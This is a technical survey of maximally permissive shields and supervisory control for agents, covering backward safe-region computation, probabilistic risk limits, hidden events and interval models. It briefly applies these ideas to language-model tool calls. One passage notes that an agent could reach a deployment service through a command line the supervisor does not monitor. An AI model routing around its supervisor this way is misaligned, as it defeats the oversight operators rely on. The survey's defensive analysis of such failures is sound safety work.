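# Least restrictive intervention when the set of safe actions is uncertain

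## What does "least restrictive" mean when the model is known?

An intervention rule takes each action an agent proposes and, before it takes effect, either allows it or replaces it with another. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or a chatbot with access to software tools. Engineers call the rule a *shield* when the system has separate, countable states and actions, a *safety filter* when the controls are continuous, such as steering and braking, and a *guardrail* when the agent is a language model. An intervention rule is *least restrictive*, or *maximally permissive*, if it is safe and allows everything that any safe rule would allow.

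The idea was defined precisely in the control theory of the 1980s. If the supervisor knows how the world responds and accepts no risk, a single rule is best, and a simple algorithm finds it. But a supervisor that cannot tell which actions are safe will block some safe ones or let some unsafe ones through, and there may be no single best way to do either. This report covers the case without uncertainty first because most methods for the uncertain case start from it.

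### Two demands on a rule

A *state* is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next, such as the position and speed of a car. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which takes the history so far and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Some states are bad, for instance a collision or a deleted database. When the rule blocks an action, a *fallback action* replaces it, such as a refusal, a stop or a recovery manoeuvre.

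*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines the two demands on a rule in terms of policies. Strong safety means that the agent's behaviour under the rule is safe whatever policy the agent follows. Strong permissiveness means that the rule leaves every safe policy unchanged. Either demand is easy to meet alone, since a rule that allows everything is fully permissive and a rule that blocks everything is safe wherever doing nothing is safe. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a history of the field, explains that permissiveness was introduced because a supervisor that disabled everything it could would often be a formally valid but trivial solution.

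One rule is more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. Two rules can each allow something the other blocks, in which case neither is more permissive, so it is not obvious that a most permissive rule exists.

### Working backwards from the bad states

The rule has to avoid not only the bad states but also every state from which reaching one has become unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The states to avoid can be found by working backwards from the bad ones.

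A small example shows the procedure. There are four ordinary states and one bad state, and the agent has two actions, a and b.

| State | a leads to | b leads to | Found dangerous | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | never | a and b |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | never | a |
| 3 | 4 | bad state | round 2 | none |
| 4 | bad state | bad state | round 1 | none |

The set of dangerous states starts with only the bad state. Each round adds the states in which every action leads into the set as it stood when the round began. Round 1 adds state 4. It does not add state 3, because action a leads from there to state 4, which was not yet in the set. Round 2 adds state 3, because both of its actions now lead into the set. Round 3 adds nothing, because action a leads from state 2 back to state 1, and state 1 has two actions that avoid the set. The procedure then stops. The safe region consists of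 states 1 and 2, and the rule allows exactly those actions that stay inside it.

So the rule blocks b in state 2, even though b leads only to state 3, where nothing bad has happened yet and the agent could still delay failure by one more step. A rule that checked only one step ahead would have allowed b in state 2 and then a in state 3, leaving the agent in state 4 with no action the rule could allow.

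In most systems an action can have more than one outcome, so the procedure treats the environment as an opponent. Let D₀ be the set of bad states. Each round forms Dₖ₊₁ by adding to Dₖ every state where every available action could lead into Dₖ. When a round adds nothing, the states outside the set form the safe region, which game theorists call the winning region. This computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The rule allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey article, illustrates this with a delivery drone flying over a grid of buildings in a south-west wind. One cell is dangerous because the drone hits a building if it flies east, and also hits one if it flies north and the wind pushes it sideways.

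The resulting rule meets both demands. From any state in the safe region, at least one action is certain to keep the agent there, so the agent can continue forever. Any action the rule blocks could lead to a state from which the environment can bring about the bad state whatever the agent does next, so a rule that allowed that action would not be safe.

State 3 is outside the safe region, so if the system starts there or a gust puts it there, the rule has no safe action to allow. The survey recommends defining a fallback strategy in advance, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the least dangerous action available.

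### Why there is a single best rule

In the four-state example, a stay-home rule allows only a in state 1, so the agent never moves. A commuter rule allows only b in state 1 and only a in state 2, so the agent shuttles between them. Both rules are safe, and neither is more permissive than the other. A merged rule that allows whatever either one allows would permit a and b in state 1 and a in state 2, which is exactly the rule that the backward computation produced. The merged rule also lets the agent do things that neither original rule permitted, such as waiting in state 1 for three turns and then making one trip out and back, and these are safe too.

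This works in general. Call a set of states closed if it contains no bad state and if, from each state in it, some action keeps the system in the set whatever the environment does. The states that can come about under a safe rule form a closed set. Any union of closed sets is also closed, because each state in the union belongs to one of those sets, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. The union of all closed sets is therefore the largest closed set, and this is the safe region. Every safe rule keeps the system within this region, so the rule that forbids only actions that could take the system out of it allows everything that any safe rule allows.

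Merging two safe rules can produce an unsafe one. The stay-home rule never lets the agent reach state 2, so it would remain safe even if it allowed b there. But if that version were merged with the commuter rule, the agent could go to state 2 and then on to state 3. Merging is therefore sound only if each rule's permissions are limited to states the agent can reach under that rule. Heck and colleagues handle this by considering only what they call canonical shields, which allow only the safest actions after any history that no permitted policy could have produced. They also show that merging can fail to preserve safety once the supervisor accepts some probability of harm.

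In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) state that, in games on graphs where the goal is that something must never happen, forbidding only the moves that leave the winning region is both safe and maximally permissive. They also show that this rule is not enough when the agent must keep returning to certain places forever, because the agent can remain in states from which this is still possible without ever doing it. The agent may delay for any finite time but not forever, so no list of forbidden moves captures the requirement exactly.

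The best rule is unique only in which actions it allows. When it blocks an action and several safe ones remain, it doesn't determine which of them to take instead, so a designer has to choose using some other criterion.

### Supervisory control

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory in the early 1980s for factories, communication networks and other systems that move from state to state in jumps. Wonham and colleagues report that the response ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata, the simple state machines the theory is based on, "have no place in control engineering".

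The survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can prevent some events, which are called controllable, but not others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. After each sequence of events, the supervisor decides which controllable events to disable. It is a pure case of an intervention rule in that it never chooses an action for the system.

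Let L be the set of all sequences that are physically possible, K the set that the designer finds acceptable, and pre(K) the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. Ramadge and Wonham call K *controllable* if, after any beginning in pre(K), every uncontrollable event that can physically occur leads to another beginning in pre(K). With Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events, the condition is

pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K).

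A specification K that fails this test cannot be enforced, because at some point an event that nobody can stop would break it. The remedy is to shrink K until it passes. Here too, sets can be merged. The union of two controllable sets of sequences is controllable, since any beginning of a sequence in the union comes from one of the two sets, and an uncontrollable event leaves it in that set. K therefore contains a single largest controllable set, the *supremal controllable sublanguage*, which Ramadge and Wonham describe as the "minimally restrictive" approximation to what the designer asked for. If the model of the system has m states and the specification has n, their procedure finds this set in at most mn rounds.

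Their best-known illustration is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, connected by one-way doors that each admit only one of the animals. The supervisor can shut any door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

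The requirement that both can return goes beyond safety. Without it, a supervisor might keep the system safe but in a state from which it could never finish a task. Control theorists call a supervisor that avoids this *nonblocking*. A largest solution still exists with this requirement, because unions also preserve this property.

The practical difficulty is the size of the model. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each already give a joint model of about ten million states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Ramadge and Wonham also noted that a best solution does not exist in some extensions of the model, including ones with communication delay.

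Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the same theory to language-model agents that call software tools. The agent's tool calls are controllable because the surrounding software can refuse them, while tool results, human decisions and outside incidents are not. In one example, an agent releases new software at a company where an incident can freeze all releases. If the supervisor can't refuse any step after the rollout starts, an incident could then occur and the release would go live during the freeze. The backward computation therefore rules out starting the rollout at all. The agent can deploy safely only if the designers split the rollout into two steps and let the supervisor refuse the second.

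Gu and Zhu also show that the most permissive rule need not be the one that interferes least often. When a supervisor disables an event in a factory machine, the machine does not keep trying it, but a language model that receives a refusal may propose the same action again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. In the four-state example, suppose the agent seldom proposes b in state 1 but proposes it 99 times out of 100 in state 2. The maximally permissive rule lets the agent into state 2 and then has to refuse b 99 times on average before the agent proposes a. A stricter rule would refuse b in state 1, usually only once, and avoid the later refusals. Gu and Zhu prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. They therefore start from the maximally permissive supervisor and remove further actions according to an estimate of what the agent is likely to propose. If the estimate is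 wrong, the result is still safe but may no longer be the least intrusive.

### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error and may try dangerous actions along the way. They build the shield from a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction, and a safety specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. The product of the two is a game between the agent and the environment. The backward computation solves this game, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

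Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at full rate with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. As in state 2 of the small example, the shield intervenes while the tank still has room.

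A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The replacement can be any safe action, but Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. The learning algorithm can either penalize a blocked choice or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. Neither method ensures that the trained agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

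*Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for a wider class of goals, traces shielding to supervisory control theory and to earlier work on monitoring programs as they run. The approach is also used for language-model agents. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that marks unsafe tool calls on a precomputed graph, blocks them, and advises the agent on what to do first.

### Three assumptions

This section assumes that the supervisor tolerates no risk, observes the state, and has a correct model. Later sections drop these assumptions.

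With zero tolerance, the rule depends only on which outcomes in the MDP are possible, not on their probabilities. This makes the rule simple to compute but can make it severe. Suppose that in state 2 of the example, action a leads to state 3 instead of state 1 once in a million attempts. State 2 is then dangerous, so the rule blocks action b in state 1, and the agent can never leave home. Heck and colleagues confirm that the classical shield meets both of their demands when the tolerated probability of harm is zero, but observe that it may then block most actions.

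The supervisor also has to determine which state the system is in. If it could not determine whether the agent had started in state 1 or state 2, it would have to block b until the agent had taken a once, which leads to state 1 from either state. The uncertainty resolves itself in this example, but not in general. Yin and Lafortune (2016) note in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* that when some events are hidden, there may be several incomparable best supervisors instead of one.

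A shield's guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model predicts. If a faulty valve let 3 litres a second into the tank, the shield would still allow it to be opened at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow. Gu and Zhu list similar failures for software agents. The interface might record a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy, or the agent might reach the deployment service through a command line that the supervisor does not monitor.

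A model can also be correct but too coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible among shields that must work in every environment consistent with the abstraction. The real environment is only one of these. The shield keeps the valve shut at 94 litres even if somebody is running a bath, because the model allows an outflow of zero.

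## Why can the single best rule disappear when some risk is allowed or the state is hidden?

When no risk is allowed, a single best rule exists because merging two safe rules gives another safe rule. Even if the supervisor's model is exactly right, this property fails once the supervisor accepts some probability of harm, and it can also fail when part of the state is hidden.

Designers accept some risk because a rule that allows none may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Sensors and motors sometimes break, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model in which they never break is too optimistic, while one that always assumes the worst is too pessimistic to be useful. The usual compromise is to limit the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state and to count a policy as safe if it stays within this limit. The rule must still make every unsafe policy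 safe and leave safe policies unchanged.

### One limit for two branches

Heck and colleagues prove that these demands can conflict. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield meets both. Their example has five states and a limit of 0.5. A fair coin sends the agent to state H or to state T. In each of these the agent can take a safe action, which ends the episode without harm, or a harmful one, which leads to the bad state for certain. Four policies matter:

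| Policy | In H | In T | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| Heads | harmful | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| Tails | safe | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| Reckless | harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield met both demands. It would have to block the reckless policy's harmful action in either H or T. If it blocked the action in H, it would also block it for the heads policy, because the two policies act identically in any run that reaches H. They differ only in what they would have done had the coin landed the other way, which cannot be observed in that run. But the heads policy is safe, so the shield should have left it alone. If the shield blocked the action in T, it would likewise interfere with the tails policy, which is also safe.

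Adding a first step adapts the example to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, this step leads to the coin flip with probability 0.2 and otherwise to safety. The total risk is then 0.1 with one harmful action and 0.2 with two. For a limit of 0.9, the step leads to the coin flip with the same probability and otherwise to the bad state, so the totals are 0.9 and 1.

With zero tolerance, whether an action is safe depends only on what can follow it. When some risk is allowed, it also depends on branches that didn't happen, because the risk from every branch counts toward the same limit. A shield that allows the harmful action only in H or only in T is safe, but merging the two shields permits the reckless policy, which takes the harmful action in both and exceeds the limit.

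A designer could get around the theorem by giving the shield more information. A shield with access to the agent's whole policy could add up the risk and intervene only if the total were too high. This is rarely practical when the policy is a large neural network, because computing the total would require querying the network about every situation that might arise. Alternatively, the agent can declare in advance how it will divide a risk budget among the branches, as in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

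### Judging each action by itself

Many probabilistic shields avoid this accounting and judge each action separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) calculated the probability of harm for critical decisions and used it to restrict a learning agent. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

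Heck and colleagues call shields of this type δ-shields, after their parameter δ. For each action, the shield computes the lowest probability of harm that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if this probability, multiplied by δ, is no greater than the lowest probability of harm achievable from the current state. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

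This test does not use the limit, so the shield can be too permissive or too strict. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and δ = 0.5, which means the shield allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the shield also allows an action with a risk of 0.2, which exceeds the limit by itself. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.05, even when the agent will never face another risky choice. An additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount, avoids the second fault but has no overall guarantee either.

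Small risks can also add up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole run is 0.1, so a safe policy can take B once. Suppose a shield allows an action whenever the agent could take it and still keep the risk from that step on within 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent avoids the bad state, the shield allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

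The survey nevertheless prefers this design. It argues that counting past risks takes options away from the agent because of dangers it has already escaped, and that rules that count them tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The right choice depends on what the limit is for. If 0.1 is the most acceptable risk from any given moment onward, past dangers are irrelevant. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and has promised that no more than about 100 will crash needs a limit on the whole flight, because about 344 could crash with the per-action shield.

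Designers who use per-action shields usually count only harm within a fixed number of steps, since over an unlimited time even a tiny recurring risk leads to harm almost surely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5 percent chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. The shields used a 20-step horizon and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed no risk, which learned to fly around the buildings. So a per-action threshold can work well in practice, but it doesn't bound the risk of a whole flight. If the four-step example were extended to 20 steps with a risk of 0.05 per step, an agent that always took the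 risky action would come to harm with probability 0.64.

### Keeping a running total

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that do keep track of risk over a run. Let m(s) and M(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of harm the agent can achieve from state s. The agent's choice d in a state may be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions, and the shield receives the probabilities as well as the action drawn. Let m(s, d) and M(s, d) be the lowest and highest probabilities of harm once the agent has made choice d in state s. Let pₖ be the probability, given the agent's choices, that the run would follow the path it did up to step k.

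The *optimistic shield* tracks the *incurred risk*, which measures how much riskier the agent has been than the safest possible policy:

incurred risk = Σₖ pₖ · [m(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)].

It allows a choice as long as this sum is at most the limit minus m(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The *pessimistic shield* tracks the *incurred safety*, which measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous possible policy:

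incurred safety = Σₖ pₖ · [M(sₖ) − M(sₖ, dₖ)].

It allows a choice only if this sum is at least M(s₀) minus the limit. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions in that state.

The two can disagree about the same choice. Consider a three-step run with a limit of 0.2. In each of the first two steps, the agent can take either a harmless action or one with a 0.1 chance of harm. In the third, a 0.1 chance of harm is unavoidable. The total risk therefore ranges from 0.1 to 0.271. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between its two actions in the first step.

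- If the agent is as careful as possible afterwards, its risk is 0.19 after the risky action and 0.1 after the harmless one, or 0.145 on average. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The optimistic shield has 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to spend, so it allows the choice.
- If the agent is as careless as possible afterwards, its risk is 0.271 or 0.19, or 0.2305 on average. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The pessimistic shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the choice.

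Unlike a per-action threshold, the optimistic shield prevents risk from accumulating along a single run. If the agent takes the risky action in the first step, it incurs a risk of 0.09. Taking it again would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks the second attempt.

Across branches it has no such protection. In the coin example, the harmful action has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in both H and T, which is exactly the allowance. The reckless policy therefore passes unchanged and is certain to come to harm. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.5, and in either state only the safe action has that much, so the shield also blocks the heads and tails policies.

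The optimistic and pessimistic shields each fully meet one of the original requirements and a weaker version of the other. The optimistic shield never intervenes on a safe policy, and the choices it allows in any one run always match those of at least one safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it intervenes only when the agent's choices so far match those of at least one unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues compare this to treating the agent as innocent until proven guilty, or guilty until proven innocent. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, a δ-shield can fail to meet even the two weaker requirements. When the risk limit is zero, the optimistic and pessimistic shields both become the classical shield of the previous section.

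### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield leaves some of the allowed risk unused. In the coin example, it could permit the harmful action in one of the two states and still be safe. Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it is safe and cannot allow another policy without becoming unsafe.

The coin example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, one such shield lets the agent take the harmful action with probability at most p in H and at most 1 − p in T. The highest possible risk is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so the shield is safe, but raising the allowed probability in either state would make it unsafe. With p = 1, the agent may always take the harmful action in H and never in T, and p = 0 reverses this.

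No saturated shield is more permissive than another. If shield A allowed everything shield B allows and more, B could have allowed more while remaining safe, so B would not have been saturated. Merging all the saturated shields of a system doesn't solve this, because the result is exactly the optimistic shield, which may be unsafe. Every saturated shield allows everything the pessimistic shield allows.

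Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield always exists, and they build shields that approach one. The procedure starts from the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, and a list of recorded behaviours, each consisting of a history and the choice the agent made at the end of it. It tentatively permits each entry in turn, calculates the highest risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield, and keeps the permission only if that risk is within the limit. The final shield allows the same behaviours on the list as some saturated shield does.

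The shield permits whichever harmful action comes first in the list, the one in H or the one in T, and must then reject the other. An unimportant behaviour early in the list can use up allowance that a more useful one needs later, so Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the list beforehand. A designer could also rank the candidates with a numerical score of permissiveness, but would then have to choose the score.

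The procedure can run on stored logs (*offline*) or while the agent is working (*online*). The online version blocks a new behaviour the first time it occurs and may permit it from the next episode on. If an agent always proposes the harmful action and the first coin lands heads, the shield permits the action in H from the second episode on and never permits it in T. The first coin toss therefore determines which of two equally safe behaviours the agent keeps.

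Updating the shield at once would spare the agent the first refusal, but the shield would then permit the harmful action in whichever state the run reached, H or T. Each update is safe by itself, but together they would let the reckless policy pass every time.

### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. *Corridor* is a 15-cell grid with slippery floors and a pit. In two drone models, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, a drone makes deliveries past obstacles and through a zone where it may hit other drones. In the fourth, a battery-powered device must serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. In each model, they tried a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acts at random.

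Each cell below gives the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, then the resulting probability of harm. The offline shield was built from a million recorded steps of that agent.

| Model and agent | Limit | Harm without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Optimistic | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% / 0 | 2.0% / 0 | 20.9% / 0.101 | 20.2% / 0.100 |
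| Battery, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% / 0 | 100% / 0.479 | 100% / 0.161 | 84.8% / 0.050 |
| Small drone model, greedy | 0.05 | 0.240 | 20.7% / 0 | 21.1% / 0.001 | 81.3% / 0.234 | 25.9% / 0.050 |
| Small drone model, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55.4% / 0 | 100% / 0.014 | 100% / 0.014 | 85.5% / 0.011 |
| Small drone model, random | 0.05 | 0.962 | 72.2% / 0 | 83.9% / 0.052 | 100% / 0.269 | 72.2% / 0 |
| Large drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% / 0 | 91.5% / 0.139 | 96.7% / 0.586 | 74.3% / 0.200 |

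The figures for the optimistic shield come from simulated episodes of 50 steps and the others from calculations on the model, so its risk over a longer run may be higher than the table suggests. Even within 50 steps, it far exceeded the limit in several cases. The theoretical weakness therefore matters in practice, at least for agents that spread their risks over many branches.

The additive δ-shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield. In the large drone model it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the offline shield did, but its design did not ensure this. The multiplicative δ-shield did no better than the classical shield in any of the tests, because every model had a policy with zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

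Allowing a small risk sometimes gives the agent much more freedom. In the large drone model, the greedy agent could carry out 74 percent of its actions instead of 16 percent. In the small drone model with a risk limit of 0.05, the gain was only five percentage points.

Guaranteeing safety for every possible policy can mean blocking an agent that would have stayed within the risk limit anyway. Without a shield, the timid agent's risk was 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, so an ideal rule would never have interfered. The offline shield still blocked about one in seven of its actions, because it must also be safe for an agent that has behaved the same way so far and then turns reckless.

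The random agent gained nothing from the offline shield, probably because the shield grants permissions for exact histories, which a random agent seldom repeats. A *memoryless* shield, which looks only at the current state, allowed this agent 74.9 percent of its actions at a risk of 0.006. But it allowed the greedy agent in the corridor only 2 percent, the same as the classical shield. Memory lets a shield use its risk allowance more precisely, but a shield without it can generalize from fewer examples.

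The shields needed modest computing resources. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield, and no shield added more than 500 megabytes of memory.

### Events the supervisor cannot see

When information is hidden, there may be no single best rule, even if no harm is tolerated. Suppose two pumps feed a tank that has room for the output of only one, and each pump can run once. The supervisor can lock either pump but receives no signal when one runs.

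A rule that locks pump 2 and leaves pump 1 free is safe, and so is the opposite rule. Merging them leaves both pumps free, and the tank may overflow. With a flow sensor, the single best rule would be to leave both pumps free until one has run and then lock the other. Without the sensor, the supervisor has no signal for when to lock it. One state in an example by Yin and Lafortune has this structure.

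In supervisory control, a set K of event sequences is *observable* if enforcing it never requires the supervisor to treat two sequences differently when it can't tell them apart. More exactly, let s and s′ be any two sequences that look the same to the supervisor and belong to pre(K), the set of beginnings of sequences in K. If K allows an event after s, and that event is physically possible after s′, then K must also allow it after s′. A supervisor can enforce K only if K is both observable and controllable.

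Let c₁ and c₂ stand for pump 1 and pump 2 running. The sets {nothing, c₁} and {nothing, c₂} are each observable, but their union is not, because "nothing" and c₁ look the same, yet c₂ is acceptable after "nothing" and causes an overflow after c₁. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call the ordinary test myopic because it compares only sequences within the set under examination and ignores those that another set would permit.

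Even when the state is hidden, a single best rule exists if the supervisor can observe every event that it can disable, as Yin and Lafortune note. A shield that checks each action as the agent takes it normally meets this condition. It can keep a list of the states the system might be in and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. That makes the rule stricter, but there is still a single best one, provided that the observations are correct (perception errors are a separate problem). The single best rule can disappear when the supervisor permits an event and cannot tell whether it happened.

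The rule can still be difficult to compute. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computing policies for MDPs with hidden state is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers can instead compute a smaller set of actions that are certain to be safe, but this also blocks some safe actions.

### Restoring a unique answer

One way to restore a single best rule is to require normality, a stronger condition than observability. A set is *normal* if, for every sequence it contains, it also contains every physically possible sequence that looks the same. The union of normal sets is normal, so there is always a largest one. But a supervisor restricted to normal sets can never disable an event it cannot observe, so in the pump example it could lock neither pump. Any normal set that contains the empty sequence, in which nothing happens,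 must also contain the overflow sequence. The method therefore finds no acceptable rule, although two obvious ones exist.

In the lecture slides *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Su calls normality too conservative but shows that it can give sensible results. In one example, two cars drive through four tracks in a warehouse and must never share any of the first three. Sensors detect when a car enters track 1 or track 4. The solution lets one car at a time through the first three tracks and needs only one traffic light, at the entrance. With full information, the second car could enter track 1 as soon as the first reached track 3.

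If the second set of sensors reports entry to track 3 instead of track 4, the solution is empty because the supervisor receives no information that the first car has left track 3. It can therefore never let the second car in, and no method could guarantee that both cars finish their trips.

Cai and colleagues propose a condition between observability and normality. The designer fixes a reference set C that contains K. The set K is *relatively observable* if it passes the observability test when s′ ranges over all of pre(C) instead of only pre(K). (They add a condition about completed tasks, which matters only when the supervisor must also avoid blocking.) Every candidate for K is therefore tested against the same set, pre(C). If an event may follow s in a union of candidates, it may follow s in at least one of them, and that candidate has already passed the test. Unions therefore preserve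 the property, and a largest relatively observable set exists.

Unlike normality, the condition allows a supervisor to disable events that it cannot observe. Cai and colleagues report that the condition permitted more behaviour than normality in two case studies, of a guideway and of automated vehicles.

The answer is unique only relative to the reference set C. In the pump example, let C contain "nothing", c₁ and c₂. The rule that permits pump 1 now fails, since c₁ would cause an overflow after the look-alike sequence c₂. The rule that permits pump 2 fails in the same way. Only the rule that locks both pumps remains, and it is stricter than either. If the designer decides in advance that pump 2 will never run and removes c₂ from C, the rule that permits pump 1 passes. A smaller reference set makes the test easier to pass, and Cai and colleagues suggest leaving out at least everything that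 the best supervisor with full observation would already prevent.

The alternative is to give up uniqueness and look for a *locally maximal* supervisor, meaning that no safe supervisor is strictly more permissive. This is the counterpart of a saturated shield. The obvious method is the greedy one of permitting as many events as possible at each decision. Yin and Lafortune point out that this can be a poor choice. Every unseen event that the supervisor permits adds to the states the system might be in, which may force the supervisor to forbid more later. The greedy result may also leave out the behaviour that the designer wanted.

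For goals more complicated than safety, even a locally maximal supervisor may not exist. For example, if the agent must eventually do something, it may always be possible to make the supervisor more permissive by allowing a longer delay. Pinchinat and Riedweg's *You Can Always Compute Maximally Permissive Controllers Under Partial Observation* gives a procedure that determines whether such a supervisor exists and constructs one if it does. The procedure covers any goal that can be written in the mu-calculus, a very general logic for describing how a system can behave over time. Its running time is doubly exponential in the problem size n, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion for n = 5.

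Yin and Lafortune start instead from behaviour that the designer wants to keep. They build a structure that contains every safe supervisor. It lists permitted decisions rather than permitted events, so for the two pumps it would contain "free pump 1", "free pump 2" and "free neither", but not "free both". Their algorithm then checks whether the designer's supervisor is maximal and, if it isn't, finds a safe one that permits everything the old one did and more. In the pump example, it can free either pump 1 or pump 2 if both start locked, but it can add nothing if pump 1 starts free.

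## What does it mean when the model is known only within bounds?

So far the supervisor has had an exact model, with every probability known. In practice somebody must estimate those probabilities. An operator may know that wind sometimes pushes a drone off course, but not whether this happens on 1 flight in 100 or 4 in 100. The supervisor then has to use an *uncertainty set*, the collection of models that could still be correct.

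The most common kind of model known only within bounds is an *interval MDP*, which has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. A *robust MDP* is more general and allows any set of transition probabilities for each action in each state.

### Safe, unsafe and undecided actions

The *pessimistic safe set* contains the actions that are safe under every model in the uncertainty set. The *optimistic safe set* contains those that are safe under at least one. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, then

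pessimistic safe set ⊆ truly safe actions ⊆ optimistic safe set.

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, an action that is safe under every model in the set is safe under the true one, and an action that is safe under the true model is safe under at least one model in the set. Both claims can fail if the set leaves out the true model.

Suppose an action is acceptable if it causes harm at most 1 percent of the time, and the supervisor has these bounds for five actions:

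| Action | Bounds on the harm rate | In the pessimistic set? | In the optimistic set? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–0.1% | yes | yes | certainly safe |
| B | 0.2–0.8% | yes | yes | certainly safe |
| C | 0.5–3% | no | yes | undecided |
| D | 2–20% | no | no | certainly unsafe |
| E | 30–60% | no | no | certainly unsafe |

The bounds on D and E are much wider than those on C, but narrowing them would not change whether D or E counts as safe. The bounds leave an action's safety undecided only when the limit falls inside its interval. With a limit of 0.1 percent, A would be safe and the other four would be unsafe.

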